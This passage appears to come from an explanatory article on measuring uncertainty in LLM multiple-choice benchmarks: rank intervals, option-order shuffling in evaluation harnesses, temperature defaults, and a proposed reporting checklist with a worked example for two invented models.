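Using only 57 of the wordings didn't change the second result, so the overlap in the third isn't just due to having fewer units. The models' relative performance varies more between subjects than between wordings. Likewise, an evaluator who treated each option ordering as a unit could get narrow rank intervals that don't show how the models would rank on other questions.

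When each subject was analyzed separately, with questions as the units, the models formed several distinct groups on clinical knowledge but were almost indistinguishable on virology. Neuhof and Benjamini also warn that a statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. They propose setting a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and counting a model as better only if its lead is significantly larger than that.

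On SWE-bench Verified, both leading models had 80% rank intervals from 1 to 6. *SOTA or Luck?* grouped models whose intervals had a rank in common and put 13 in the top tier. *What Comes Next?* rejects tiers built by chaining neighboring models that aren't significantly different, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equal. A tier is still a useful summary if readers understand that the data can't rank the models within it.

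Both approaches assume the evaluator decided in advance how much data to collect. Someone who keeps adding questions until a leader emerges will declare false winners too often. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops rank sets meant to stay valid when results are checked repeatedly, and tests them on results from 395 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU.

These sets and intervals cover uncertainty from tasks, questions, subjects or prompt wordings, and none of the studies varied option order by itself. To include order, an evaluator can average each question's results over several orderings and then apply the same methods to the averages.

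### What evaluators do now

Current tools make it possible to vary the order, but evaluators often use only one ordering per question.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, can shuffle answer options when it loads a dataset, and a seed makes the shuffle reproducible, according to UK AISI's *Solvers* page. The page's MMLU example keeps the published order. In another example, UK AISI loads HellaSwag with the seed 42, so every model evaluated with the same code gets the same shuffled options. Running the benchmark with four different seeds would test every model on the same four random orderings.

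Epoch AI, a research group, uses Inspect to run most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. *Epoch AI GPQA implementation*, code published by tadamcz, shuffles each question's options once, on loading, and keeps that order for all 16 repeats. The repeats average out random variation in the answers, but not the effect of option order. The code sets no seed, so two models generally get different orderings, which adds some error to the difference between their scores.

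Shuffling the options again for each repeat would require no extra calls. Suppose a model scores 80% on the 198 questions, with a variance of 0.10 between questions, 0.03 from order and 0.03 from random answering. Over 16 repeats, the standard error would be 2.6 points with one fixed ordering per question and 2.3 points with a new random ordering each time. Epoch AI's error bars extend one standard error in each direction, so they are about 68% intervals, not 95% intervals.

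Harnesses also differ in their default temperature. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists a default of 0 for models accessed through an API in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and 1.0 in the code released with gpt-oss. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions, these differences weren't statistically significant.

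Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, which triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeating it no longer helps.

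Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the temperature to 0 for non-reasoning models and usually to 0.6 for reasoning models. It runs Global-MMLU-Lite and MMMU Pro only once per model, so each question appears in only one ordering. Global-MMLU-Lite has about 400 questions per language, so at 80% accuracy the standard error for each language is about 2 points.

The SCORE tests described earlier do vary option order, and their code is part of lm-evaluation-harness. NVIDIA's *SCORE Leaderboard* reports each model's mean, lowest and highest accuracy, and its consistency rate. The consistency rate is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that match. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 70B has a mean accuracy of 66.6%, with a range of 55.2% to 70.7%, and a consistency rate of 73.2%.

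These figures combine runs that varied option order with runs that varied the prompt wording or random seed, so a reader can't tell how much of the range comes from order. The leaderboard lists six models, all from 2024.

A paired comparison also needs each model's result on every question. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that reads the output of lm-evaluation-harness and calculates paired differences and errors for clustered data. Its methods are decades old, but the library makes them easy to use with evaluation results.

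### What a leaderboard entry should report

Paruchuri and colleagues found no flip rate across orderings in any model card they checked. An entry for a multiple-choice benchmark should include:

- The benchmark's version, number of questions and score from random guessing.
- The prompt, the temperature and the method for reading the model's choice.
- The number of orderings per question, how the evaluator chose them, the seed, and whether every model got the same ones.
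- Average accuracy, with a standard error based on whole questions.
- The flip rate across orderings, and the flip rate over as many repeats of one ordering.
- Accuracy for each letter of the correct option, or at least RStd.
- The paired difference from a named rival, with a 95% interval.
- The model's rank interval and the set of possible winners.
- A file with the result for every question and ordering.

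The flip rate should appear alongside accuracy because a model can answer consistently and still answer poorly. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) asked seven models to convey a hidden pair of objects by choosing one option from a fixed menu. All seven models' choices depended reliably on the item under each of three scoring rules, giving 21 positive results. But in eight of these, the main measure of how the model chose was statistically indistinguishable from random choice.

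Here is a filled-in example for two invented models on a leaderboard of 12. The benchmark has 1,000 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25% on average. The models answer without written reasoning at temperature 0, and a program extracts the letter. Each question appears in all four rotations of a random ordering, which is drawn with seed 7 and is the same for all the models.

| | Model X | Model Y |
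|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (standard error) | 76.2% (1.3) | 73.7% (1.3) |
| Flip rate, four orderings | 11% | 14% |
| Flip rate, one ordering four times | 4% | 6% |
| RStd | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Rank interval (95%) | 1–5 | 1–7 |
| Possible winner | Yes | Yes |

X leads Y by 2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.06 and a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.6. Four of the 12 models are possible winners.

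If someone had decided in advance to compare only X and Y, X's lead of 2.4 standard errors would be good evidence that X is better, since a single comparison requires 1.96. But ruling Y out as the best of 12 models requires a lead of about 2.5 standard errors, because Y has 11 rivals and any of them could be ahead by luck. Y could therefore still be the best, although it probably isn't as good as X.
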